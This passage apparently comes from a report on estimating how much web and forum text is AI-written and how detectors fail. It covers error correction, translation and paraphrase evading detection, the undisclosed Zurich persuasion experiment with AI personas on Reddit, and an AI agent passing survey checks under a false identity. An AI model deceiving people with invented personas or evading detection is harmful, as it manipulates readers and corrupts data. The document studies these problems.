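| Detectors | Open Pangram | Open Pangram, and Binoculars for pages with English text |
| Correction for detector errors | None | For false positives and misses |
| Latest share with AI text | 10% | 23.6% |

Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 percent for English-only pages. Limiting the comparison to English therefore widens the gap, so language doesn't explain it.

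Most of the gap between 32.8 percent and Pew Research Center's 10 percent comes from the choice of pages. Only about 58 percent of the captured pages have at least 500 characters of main text. Pew also counted the shorter ones, such as login pages and menus, which a detector is unlikely to flag. If none of these shorter pages contained AI text, 32.8 percent of the longer English pages would be about 19 percent of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the same detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of pages without their selection. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but its lower end is 3 points above Pew's figure.

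The threshold may account for the rest. Pew Research Center chose a cut-off of 0.2 because it gave results close to those of Pangram 3.3, then the commercial version. Visokay and colleagues set theirs to give 1 percent false positives on test collections, but it gave 4.5 percent on real English pages from before 2022. They subtract such errors in their final estimate, but the 13 to 19 percent figure counts flagged pages, so it would still include them. Their final estimate also adds the AI pages that the detector probably missed, which Pew's figure leaves out.

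In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35 percent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. The 10 percent figure covers all pages, including those too old to have been written by a chatbot. The higher figure is more relevant to someone gathering new writing, although few pages carry a date and those that do aren't a random selection.

Both studies are better guides to the overall trend than to any one page. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, and the two versions agreed on 96 percent of them. But because both pass most pages, they would have agreed on about 90 percent even if each had flagged pages at random at the same rates. The estimate from Visokay and colleagues depends on an assumption about how detector accuracy has changed since 2021. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave 22 to 24 percent, but assuming no change gave 27.7 percent and fitted the data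 much worse.

Neither figure measures how much AI text is in a collector's forum threads. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or on sites that block it, which rules out most large social media platforms. Visokay and colleagues also treat a page of comments as a single document. Prevalence differs a good deal between kinds of site, so the collector has to estimate it for her own collection.

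### From flags to a corrected estimate

The share of texts that a detector flags is not the prevalence, because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. Let s be the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence. The detector flags a share s of the AI texts and a share f of the human ones, so

flagged share = πs + (1 − π)f.

Solving for π gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

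Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen formula and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 texts are AI-written or AI-edited, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 900 of the AI texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. About 91 percent of its 990 flags are correct. If a researcher discards the flagged texts, the 100 AI texts that the detector missed make up about 1.1 percent of the remaining 9,010. She can estimate the original share of AI texts by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Here that gives (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.1, or 10 percent.

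Suppose instead that most of the AI texts are only edited and the sensitivity is 50 percent. The detector flags 500 of them and the same 90 human ones. She keeps 9,410 texts, of which 500, or 5.3 percent, are AI. If she still believes the sensitivity is 90 percent, the formula will give a prevalence of 5.5 percent instead of the true 10 percent. She can't notice this mistake from the flags alone.

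The table repeats the calculation for other illustrative prevalences, always with 1 percent false positives.

| Prevalence | Flags that are right (90% sensitivity) | AI share of kept texts (90% sensitivity) | AI share of kept texts (50% sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 24% | 97% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| 33% | 98% | 4.7% | 19.9% |

If the detector catches 90 percent of AI text, every row of the table meets the 6.7 percent limit from the earlier example of family disputes. If it catches 50 percent, the collection exceeds that limit once about an eighth of the original texts involve AI. Where AI text is rare, screening hardly improves the collection, and more than half of the writers it excludes didn't use AI. AI text can be common among some members of a site and rare among others. Ruby found that Pangram flagged 74 percent of sampled posts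 by new LessWrong members in 2026, but 6 percent of those by established members.

Detectors probably don't wrongly flag human texts at random, so discarding even 1 percent of those texts can skew a collection. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which commercial detectors flagged 48 to 76 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors do much better overall, but Visokay and colleagues still found that Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of old pages containing both English and another language, perhaps partly because of the sites' templates. Suppose that 5 percent of repliers hold some view, and that the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of their replies and 1 percent of everyone else's. The view's share of the kept texts falls to 4.1 percent, a loss of almost a fifth. This breaks the rule that a rare reason must keep 90 percent of its share, even though no AI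 text got in.

The best remedy is for the researcher to measure both of the detector's error rates on her own kind of text. She can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on replies posted to the same forum before chatbots, and check whether the rate is higher for some groups of writers. She can then ask several current chatbots to answer old dilemmas and to edit old human replies, and count how many the detector flags. This measures the detector's sensitivity only to the kinds of AI use she thought to imitate. She should report results for AI-written and AI-edited replies separately, because nobody knows the mix in the real threads.

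### Limits in theory

Detection depends on AI text being different from human text, and that difference may shrink. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can do. It measures the difference by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a human text falls in the set and the chance that an AI text does. TV is 0 if people and models write each text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

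The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with 1 percent false positives can catch no more than 11 percent of AI texts. Applying this limit at every possible threshold gives a ceiling on the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) writes the ceiling as

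AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan and colleagues show that the highest possible score for a detector depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. The highest possible score is about 0.6 when TV is 0.1, and 0.995 when TV is 0.9. They expect TV to fall as models improve, and they also show that rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect.

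Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this limit applies to one text at a time. If a detector can examine many texts from the same source, TV for the whole batch approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. For example, if a phrase appears in 60 percent of AI replies and 50 percent of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, TV for a single reply is 0.1. In 100 replies, the phrase should appear about 60 times if AI wrote them all and about 50 times if people did. Chance usually moves these counts by about five, so the two cases overlap much less than for a single reply. TV rises to nearly 0.7, and the ceiling on the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

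Both results are correct, and the success of the best detectors on long texts suggests that TV is still large for unedited chatbot prose. More text helps a collector find automated accounts, which may post hundreds of AI replies, and a long reply gives her more evidence than a short one. But if a member has written his own replies for years and pastes in one from a chatbot, his other posts don't help her detect it, because they are evidence about his own writing and not about that reply.

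## Why AI help is hard to detect in opinion and argument

AI detectors classify a text by its wording, but people who collect moral data want the writer's judgment and reasons. A chatbot can supply both to someone who then writes every word themselves, which leaves nothing in the wording for a detector to find. A chatbot can also reword a reply whose judgment and reasons are entirely the writer's own, and a good detector will often flag the result.

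Much AI help involves contributing to a text without writing all of it. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which users asked for changes to their own text in about two thirds of the messages about writing.

### AI use on the opinion pages

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, researchers ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. They also ran it on 44,803 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025.

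Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the articles in the first collection. At the three national papers that summer, it flagged 4.56 percent of opinion pieces and 0.71 percent of other articles. False positives can't explain much of this, because Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. Guest pieces by politicians, executives and scientists accounted for much of the AI use, while veteran columnists accounted for almost none. Pangram also flagged replies in two advice columns, including the popular *Dear Annie*.

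Over the three years, Pangram labelled 0.85 percent of the opinion pieces as mixed and 0.11 percent as AI-generated, so about nine in ten flagged pieces were mixed. The mixed label doesn't show whether AI polished a paragraph or supplied the argument. The researchers also counted Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" verdicts as mixed, so some mixed pieces may simply be uncertain cases.

Few writers tell their readers when they use AI. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 of the writers had disclosed AI use. These articles came from the first collection, so the disclosure rate could be different on the national opinion pages.

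Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, and every count depends on its product. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflict of interest, also found very few false positives, which makes the flags more credible. But Pangram would miss a guest writer who got an argument from a chatbot and wrote it up alone, so 4.56 percent probably understates AI help in these pieces.

### One argument with five kinds of help

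In an invented example, a man answers the woman who inherited her father's house:

> Id say youd be wrong to keep it all. Your brother gave up his job for your dad, and your dad was to ill by the end to fix the will. I nursed my mum for two years and my sisters never even thanked me. Give him half.

If a writer asks a chatbot to correct only the spelling, "youd" becomes "you'd" and "to ill" becomes "too ill". The moral content stays the same, and a detector should not flag the text. Thai and colleagues treat changes this small as human writing when they train their detector. But a chatbot may change more than the user requested. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6 percent of human essays after a language model had made minor corrections. A collector who discards such texts loses judgments that are still entirely human.

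Suppose he asks for a clearer version and gets this: "It would be unfair to keep everything. Your brother sacrificed his career to care for your father, who was too unwell to update his will. Consider sharing the proceeds with him." The verdict is still against her, but "wrong" has become "unfair", the half share has become a suggestion to share an unspecified amount, and his mother is no longer mentioned. A detector would probably flag a longer text rewritten like this, since Pangram 4 flagged 94.3 percent of essays that a model had rewritten while keeping their content.

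The man might instead ask a chatbot for the best objection to his view. It replies that the father may have left her the house because her brother already owned one. The man finds this convincing and adds, in his own words, "unless hes already got a place". A detector would find no AI-written text, but the chatbot has given him a condition he hadn't thought of, which reverses his advice if the brother owns a flat.

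When the chatbot writes the outline, it also does most of the reasoning. It proposes that a legal right to the house doesn't settle what is fair, that nursing is work, and that the sister should therefore pay her brother what a carer would have earned. The man agrees and writes this up himself. The verdict still favours the brother, but the reason is now that she owes him wages, rather than that she owes him half because of what he gave up. Under the new reasoning, she would owe him nothing if their father had paid him.

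A detector would usually miss AI help when a person writes the text from an AI's outline. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 short stories from outlines of AI-written stories. Pangram 4 flagged only 8 percent of them, and it probably flagged those because the writers had kept character names that are typical of AI, such as Mara.

Finally, he can ask the chatbot for a complete reply and post it unchanged. The judgment, reasons and wording then all come from the chatbot. Good detectors nearly always catch this in a long text. But the man's original reply has only 48 words, and an AI draft of that length would be too short for Open Pangram.

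A detector is therefore much more likely to flag the reply a chatbot rephrased than the one he wrote from a chatbot's outline, although the outline changed the reasoning far more. Suppose a forum has 100 replies of each kind, and Pangram's results for essays and stories apply to them. A collector who discards every flagged reply will keep about 6 of the rephrased replies, which give people's own reasons, and about 92 of those written from outlines, which give a chatbot's reasons.

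### Measuring how much AI has changed

Newer detectors estimate the amount of editing instead of only classifying a text as human or AI. Thai and colleagues trained theirs on human texts paired with AI-edited versions, so it can score an edited text without the original. On their own test texts, it sorted human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* separately tested a smaller version of the detector, which caught 91 percent of edited texts when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human ones.

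The detector in *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI changed each word and how large the change was. The overall score is the share of words changed multiplied by the average size of those changes, measured from 0 to 1. A text with 60 percent of its words changed at an average size of 0.2 scores 0.12, as does one with 12 percent of its words changed at the maximum size of 1.

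Neither number measures how much the moral content has changed. If a chatbot reverses the verdict of a 48-word reply by inserting one "not", the true score is about 0.02, because only one of the 49 words is new. Deletions are a bigger problem. Bao and colleagues can label only words that are still in the edited text, so a deleted word gets no label. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues use also ignores pure deletion, so it would count no change if a chatbot cut only the sentence about the man's mother.

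Detectors also have trouble when people edit AI text. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that detectors did well on texts in which AI had filled a gap or continued a passage, but much worse on texts that people had edited by hand.

### Looking for AI ideas

A few researchers are trying to detect where the content came from. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) distinguishes a text's creator from its editor, using the way the text's parts support one another as evidence of who created it.

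Rajendhran and colleagues use language models to reduce each document to an outline that lists its points in new wording. They trained a classifier, IdeaLens, on the outlines of about a million web pages, using Pangram's classification of each page as an approximate label. Because the outlines contain little of the original wording, the classifier has to rely mostly on the ideas.

IdeaLens flagged 94.9 percent of the documents that language models wrote from only a topic, but just 6.8 percent of those they wrote from full outlines of human documents. Pangram 4 flagged 92.4 percent of the documents written from those outlines. IdeaLens also flagged 68 percent of the 50 stories that people had written from AI outlines, though with so few stories the true rate could be anywhere from 54 to 79 percent.

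This is promising for essays and op-eds, but not yet for forum replies. The classifier was trained only on pages of at least 500 words and is weaker on short texts. It labels each document as a whole, so it can't identify which one of three reasons came from a chatbot. It also treats generic details as a sign of AI. A chatbot answering the woman's post can reuse its specific details, such as the brother's job and the father's illness, which may make the chatbot's reasons look human.

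### Short comments, translations and second-language writers

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram only on short passages that AI or a person had written in full. A short comment that AI has only edited gives a detector even less evidence of AI use.

Translation can hide AI writing. In the newspaper study, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram gave the translations lower AI scores on average and classified them the same way as the English originals 83.2 percent of the time. In most of the mismatches, it flagged the English article but not the translation. A collector should therefore screen the original when it is available.

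In the 2023 test that revealed a bias against second-language writers, asking ChatGPT to improve the essays' word choices made false flags much rarer, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Writers could therefore avoid a false accusation by using AI.

Current results depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers wrote before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was 0.0 percent for Binoculars, 25.2 percent for Fast-DetectGPT and 93.1 percent for RoBERTa. After professional editors revised the manuscripts, the rate rose to 31.6 percent for Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent for another detector, MAGE. The study included no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, and one of its authors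 works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

The older explanation for why detectors wrongly flag second-language writers was that they use more predictable words. That isn't true everywhere, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers of Czech were less predictable on average than native ones. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported from its own testing that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most forum replies are shorter than that, so the finding doesn't reassure someone who collects them.

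### Whether the writer's approval is enough

In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized the US Treasury secretary in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Pangram flagged as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he told NOTUS (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*), and he compared it to using a calculator. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, doesn't let his staff use AI to draft columns, Talking Biz News reported. But he defended the op-ed in a statement that Jewish World Review reprinted, on the grounds that "nobody can doubt" that it is Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". IdeaLens also classified the op-ed's ideas as AI-generated, though Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this isn't direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it.

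There is a reasonable case for Gigot's view. People have long taken arguments from friends, priests and newspapers, and public figures have had staff to write for them. Someone who reads a text, agrees with it and signs it has adopted it as his own. AI may even make the record more accurate when a person knows what he thinks but struggles to write it down.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports an experiment that gives this view some support. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then received AI versions based on their paragraph, their notes or just a rating of how far they agreed. They could edit the AI versions until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version 63 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

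But the writers had edited the AI version only 23 percent of the time. Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs were written judged the writers of the AI versions to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group about such effects didn't make them edit more or change which version they preferred. People might take more care when more is at stake, but the writers' approval here was poor evidence that the text matched their opinions.

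AI help can also change the writer's own opinion, which the writer relies on when deciding whether to approve the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about social media, some with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the published version of that work covered moral questions such as the death penalty. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.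 The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose, so an ordinary chatbot may have a smaller effect.

Even if every writer's approval were sincere and well informed, it would not make the replies independent. A friend influences a few people, but one chatbot can push millions in the same direction. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the answers of any two people have a correlation of r because of a shared influence, n answers are worth only

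n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,000 replies and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20.

A person's approval of the text is therefore enough for a survey of current beliefs, if the text states them accurately, but not for testing or correcting a model. If the man sincerely adopts the chatbot's argument about wages, it becomes his opinion, but his reply is very weak evidence that the chatbot was right.

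### What a collector can do

The easiest step is to ask writers what help they had. To Vima reports that Gigot doubts this is practical, because editors might have to question every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. A collector can make it easier by asking five yes-or-no questions, one for each kind of help the man could have had. "Did you use AI?" is too vague, since someone who only asked a chatbot for objections may honestly answer no.

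Writers' honest answers about AI use can still be wrong, because the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in control even when the assistant had supplied their topics. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used participants' saved chats to check their estimates of how much text AI had written. A collector who commissions new writing can also ask for the chats.

She can also have people record their verdict and main reasons before they get any help, then keep that note with the drafts. Comparing the note with the final text will show that the man's mother is missing from the final text, which no detector could show. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a numerical version of this comparison. It calculates how much more predictable the final text becomes once a model has the writer's own input. If the text contains 200 bits of information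 alone and 120 bits given the input, the writer contributed 80 of the 200 bits, or 40 percent. This measures quantity, so it could still miss a changed "not".

For existing threads, she can interview a random sample of the writers, including those whose replies no detector flagged. She should ask where each reason came from and then change a detail of the case, for example by asking the man whether the brother would still deserve a share if their father had paid him. A confused answer suggests he borrowed the reason without thinking it through. If he answers well, he understands the reason, though he may not have thought of it himself.

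Suppose 30 of 200 people whose replies the detector didn't flag say a chatbot gave them a reason. That is 15 percent, give or take 5 points, and probably an underestimate, because some people will have forgotten and others won't admit it. The tolerance for the family-dispute test set excludes AI-suggested replies and allows at most 6.7 percent contamination, so the collection would fail even if every reply in it had passed the detector.

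## Finding places where people still write and speak without AI

If 15 percent of the replies that pass a detector still contain a chatbot's reasons, a better detector won't fix the collection. The collector can instead look for settings where few people had AI help. Screening can treat some writers unfairly, and in these settings she may be able to skip it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested an old detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5 percent of the rest.

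### Websites by type and language

In Pew Research Center's 2026 samples, the detector Open Pangram flagged about 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov sample had only 669 pages, and the detector flagged about five of them. The corrected estimates by Visokay and colleagues are higher but in much the same order: 29.5 percent for .com, 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu, and 5.8 percent for .gov.

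They also sorted sites by how central they are, meaning how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appears on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites, a group of about 900 that includes Wikimedia and the European Union. It appears on 27.5 percent of pages on the least central sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages.

This is discouraging for anyone looking for moral data. Government and university pages rarely contain judgments about who was wrong in a family quarrel. Personal pages might, but they belong to the group with the most AI text. However, that group also includes businesses such as dog-walking services and roofing contractors, and the estimate doesn't separate their advertising from people's diaries.

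Official sources may also contain AI-written text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) ran press releases from United Nations country teams through the AI detector GPTZero, which flagged 1.6 percent of those from 2022 and as many as 20 percent of those from 2024, possibly because staff had used AI to translate them into English.

Language is an unreliable guide too. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 17 percent of pages with no English, about half the rate for English-only pages, and the gap remained when they compared similar kinds of site. But the audit of 1,528 American newspapers found more AI use in articles in other languages than in English ones. Both results can be correct, because a Polish website usually has Polish writers, while an American paper with few Spanish-speaking staff may use a chatbot to produce its Spanish pages. A collector should therefore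 measure AI use in the outlets she wants rather than assume that another language is safer.

### What detectors find on Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for AI comments in 51 Reddit forums from January 2022 to December 2024. They were deliberately strict, counting a comment as AI only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99 and ignoring comments of under 250 tokens. The length limit removed about three quarters of the 38 million comments they had collected. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimate.

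Researchers report the least AI use in discussion forums such as r/changemyview and r/politics, where the highest share in any month was 1.28 percent. In the other types of forum, the highest monthly share ranged from 3.1 to 8.5 percent. They suggest this is because people who join a debate want to make their own arguments.

The average rates show a different pattern from the peaks. On average, comments in social support forums were flagged less than half as often as those in discussion forums. Social support forums supplied 50 percent of the comments but only 27 percent of the flagged ones, while discussion forums supplied 16 percent of the comments and 21 percent of the flagged ones. The social support group includes r/AITAH, where people post the same kind of quarrel as on r/AmItheAsshole.

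Low figures may also mean the detector is missing AI text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, had four language models reply to real Reddit posts and tested whether Fast-DetectGPT could tell the replies from human ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the detector scored 0.79 on GPT-4o's replies but only 0.55 to 0.66 on those of the other three models.

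Ibrahim and Zaki also compared Reddit text from 2021–22 with text from 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in forums that answer practical questions than in hobby forums, and comments showed no such rise. This comparison can't detect an increase that affected both kinds of forum equally.

The most recent figures come from a browser extension that runs Pangram on what its users read. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the extension classed 11.6 percent of Reddit's top-level posts as AI-written between April and June 2026, but 98.1 percent of replies as human. It skips anything under 50 words, and the data come only from users who agreed to share them. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive said the true rates are probably higher,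 because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI content.

The difference between posts and replies helps a collector, because the verdicts are in the replies. Russo and colleagues collected 684,360 direct replies to their 22,451 posts, or about 30 per post. Most of those judgments may be in people's own words even when a chatbot wrote the dilemma. But if the chatbot makes the poster sound more sympathetic, it may shift all 30 verdicts at once.

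### Why moderators suspect far more

In December 2025, Wired quoted Reddit moderators who suspected that up to half of posts involved AI. Several differences could explain why this estimate seems to conflict with the detectors' figures. The moderators were judging posts, not replies, a year after La Cava and colleagues' data end. They also see posts that they then remove, and they may count human posts that a chatbot has polished.

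Moderators who try to identify AI-generated text probably make many mistakes. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. The moderators looked for signs of AI use in the wording and in how an account behaved, which took a lot of time and was often inaccurate.

An invented example shows how a moderator and a researcher could report very different numbers for one forum. Of 1,000 new posts, AI wrote 150 and edited another 150. The moderator suspects all 300 and a quarter of the 700 human posts, for a total of 475, or nearly half. She removes 100 of the AI-written posts. A researcher later runs a detector on the remaining 900. It flags 45 of the 50 remaining AI-written posts and 30 of the 150 edited ones, so he reports 8 percent. The true share of posts that AI wrote or edited was 30 percent before the removals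 and 22 percent after.

Researchers could choose forums that ban AI text, but few forums have any rule about AI. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, found that only 1.2 percent of Reddit forums had one in November 2024, though 17 percent of the largest did. Such rules were less common in support communities, which had little AI text in La Cava and colleagues' data. A ban may show that members care about writing for themselves, or that the forum already has a problem with AI text.

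### The Zurich experiment

r/changemyview would have seemed a good source, because its members argue at length and its moderators are strict. Yet this was where the University of Zurich team posted its undisclosed AI comments, to see whether AI could change people's minds. The comments came from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

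404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the researchers personalized some of the comments. A second language model guessed a member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the reply was tailored to those guesses. One account posed as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. A third claimed to have been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman.

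The team's draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no member had said they suspected AI wrote them. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the accounts. La Cava and colleagues' data include the first weeks of the experiment, and r/changemyview's share in those months was no higher than 1.28 percent.

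The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the team eventually abandoned the study.

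About 1,700 AI-written comments would hardly change a count of verdicts on a large forum, but they do more damage to a record of the reasons people give. Readers give weight to what a shelter worker says about violent men because she has met such men. A collector would have recorded an AI's comment in that role as testimony, along with replies from people it had persuaded.

The moderators published a list of the accounts, so she can remove the comments those accounts posted and mark the threads they appeared in. If she has an older copy of the forum, she can also run her detector on those comments. Few other collections contain AI text known to have passed as human in a real moral argument, so this would be an unusually realistic test of the detector's sensitivity.

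### Speech and supervised writing

An interviewer could visit people at home, read them the question about the father's house, and ask for a verdict and reasons. Nobody could paste in an answer, and anyone who didn't know the question beforehand couldn't have asked a chatbot about it. This would rule out AI-written and AI-edited answers and nearly all AI-suggested ones. Answers could still be AI-shaped, because someone may have discussed a similar quarrel with a chatbot before the interview.

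Some evidence suggests that chatbots already affect speech. Yakura (who later led the experiments with Talkie) and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than expected from earlier trends. Some may have been reading chatbot-drafted scripts, but the increase also appeared in unscripted conversation. The increase shows that spoken language is not independent of AI, though people can pick up a chatbot's words without picking up moral views from it.

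How well a spoken or supervised setting works depends on its details:

- **Speeches.** A prepared speech is writing read aloud. In 2025 the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained in Parliament that colleagues were using ChatGPT for theirs. Replies to interruptions are safer.
- **Citizens' assemblies.** Members chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and vote. Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 members and a chair, produced both recorded arguments and vote counts in 2017. Today's members could consult a chatbot between weekends, so the organizers should record everyone's verdict and reasons at the first session.
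- **Court testimony.** A witness under cross-examination has to answer alone, but mostly says what happened, not whether it was wrong.
- **Handwritten answers.** Handwriting proves little by itself, since anyone can copy from a screen. It works if people write in a room with a supervisor and without their phones, though this puts people who find writing hard at a disadvantage.

Transcription software can add AI-generated text to a record of human speech. In a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 percent of transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. A collector should therefore keep the recordings and have a person check the transcripts against them.

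### Online surveys and paid tasks

Online surveys are much cheaper than interviews, but nobody supervises the people who answer. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 percent of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of crowd workers used a language model for a summarizing task. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste reduced that share by about half.

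A program can also take the whole survey. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that kept up an invented identity across questions and passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, the trick questions surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents.

This matters for the audit of 200 dilemmas, which needs 100 judges for each case. Suppose 60 percent of unaided judges would side with the brother, but 34 of the 100 ask a chatbot and 90 percent of those adopt its view that he is right. Then about 70 percent of the judges would side with him (0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × 90). A collector who recruits her judges online could mistake that 10-point error for a change in moral opinion.

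### The people in low-AI settings

People who rarely use AI are not representative of the public. Pew Research Center reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots and 24 percent do so daily. In an earlier Pew survey, from 2025, 58 percent of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent of those 65 and over. The figure was 52 percent for people with postgraduate degrees and 18 percent for those with no more than a high school education. Use also tends to rise with income and differs between language groups.

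The error from sampling too many older people can easily exceed the error from AI text that the collector is trying to avoid. Suppose 60 percent of people over 65 and 35 percent of younger adults think the brother deserves half the house, and a fifth of adults are over 65. The true figure is 40 percent. If she collects 1,000 handwritten answers at places where 70 percent of the people are over 65, she gets 52.5 percent, which is 12.5 points too high. A forum with the right mix of ages and 10 percent AI text would be off by only 3 points if the level of support for the brother in AI text differed from that in human text by 30 points.

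She can correct for age by giving each younger person's answer about nine times the weight of an older person's. That brings the estimate back to 40 percent, but the 1,000 answers are then only as precise as about 460 from a balanced sample. The correction also assumes that the younger people she found think like other younger people. They may not if they avoid chatbots out of distrust or because they can't afford a good phone.

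Weighting helps least with questions about AI itself. Someone who has never used a chatbot can judge whether it was wrong to let one write a father's eulogy, but can't say what it was like to rely on one the week of the funeral. A collection without AI users would leave out the people who know such situations best.

### A scoring sheet

The collector can compare settings by scoring each from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on the same six questions. The scores and costs here are illustrative. The interviews are with adults at randomly chosen addresses who don't know the interview questions in advance.

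| Question | Replies on r/AmItheAsshole, 2026 | Paid online survey | Recorded home interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the setting stop AI from writing or editing the answer? | 0: no | 0: no | 2: yes |
| Does it stop AI from suggesting reasons? | 0: no | 0: no | 2: nearly always |
| How low is measured AI use? | 1: about 2% of longer replies across Reddit, but detectors miss some | 0: about a third in one sample | 1: unmeasured, but little opportunity |
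| Does it record verdicts and reasons? | 2: both, often in detail | 1: both, but reasons are short | 2: both, with follow-up questions |
| Do the people resemble the public? | 0: self-selected Reddit users | 1: quotas for age and sex | 1: random addresses, but many refuse |
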